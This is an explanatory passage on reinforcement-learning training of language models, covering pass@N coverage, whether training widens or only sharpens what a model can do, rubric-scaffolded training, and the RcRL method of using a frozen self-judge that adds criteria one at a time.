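Researchers measure coverage with pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Its accuracy is 25.5%, but in 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training changes these rates to 90% and zero, accuracy rises to 45% while pass@1024 falls to 50%.

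Coverage can rise or fall even when a program supplies the reward. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.7% to 33.5% after mathematics training, while its pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, pass@1024 rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. Each exam has only 30 problems, so both changes in pass@1024 amount to two problems. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so random guessing would find the answer to about 64% of problems in 1,024 attempts.

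Results on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, are better evidence that training can widen coverage. The model's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when the training data also included code. Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw coverage increase on Zebra Puzzle too.

The evidence from the solutions themselves is also mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues had a language model sort the approaches in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. On one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 answers. This doesn't prove that training created a new approach, because the base model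 might have used binary search if given more attempts.

Sharpening could still be very useful, because a model may be capable of much better answers than it usually gives, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they put the rubric in an untrained policy's prompt. Rubric-scaffolded training, introduced in 2025, first gives the policy the rubric to help it produce good answers, since a reward can't reinforce answers the policy never produces. Training then removes the rubric, so the policy has to write such answers unaided. The policy still won't learn anything the rubric leaves out.

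### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues tested whether a model can keep improving for longer when it acts as its own judge. Their method, RcRL, uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare the policy's rollouts in pairs, on one criterion at a time. For example, a rollout that beats five of the seven others on plot earns 5/7 for that criterion.

Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so with three criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The researchers chose this interval because training on one criterion alone improved overall story quality only until about step 100. After that, quality declined even though the score on that criterion kept rising.

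With Qwen3-4B, RcRL kept improving past 1,000 steps, while training with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the RcRL model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. On FictionBench, a set of story prompts judged by GPT-5.2, the RcRL model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the fixed-rubric model. A model trained with pairwise comparisons but without the gradual addition of criteria reached 69.6%, so the comparisons seem to account for most of RcRL's advantage in fiction.

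The policy therefore wrote better than its judge, a copy of the original model, but it still won only 40.0% of comparisons with the slightly larger Qwen3-8B, up from 12.1% before training.

RcRL also raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 13.5% for rubrics written for each prompt. But the researchers based its 13 criteria on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. The policy didn't need a stronger model to grade it, but it did learn from medical knowledge that people had put into the criteria. If a small judge model can't identify the right dose of a drug, its grades can't teach the policy that dose unless a criterion states it.

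The grader can also improve during training, as DeepSeekMath-V2's did. Yang and colleagues use a five-level scale of independence from human supervision. They describe the top level, a loop in which policies, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together, as idealized. Mathematicians could confirm that DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs were valid, but no comparably firm test exists for a story or a legal memorandum.
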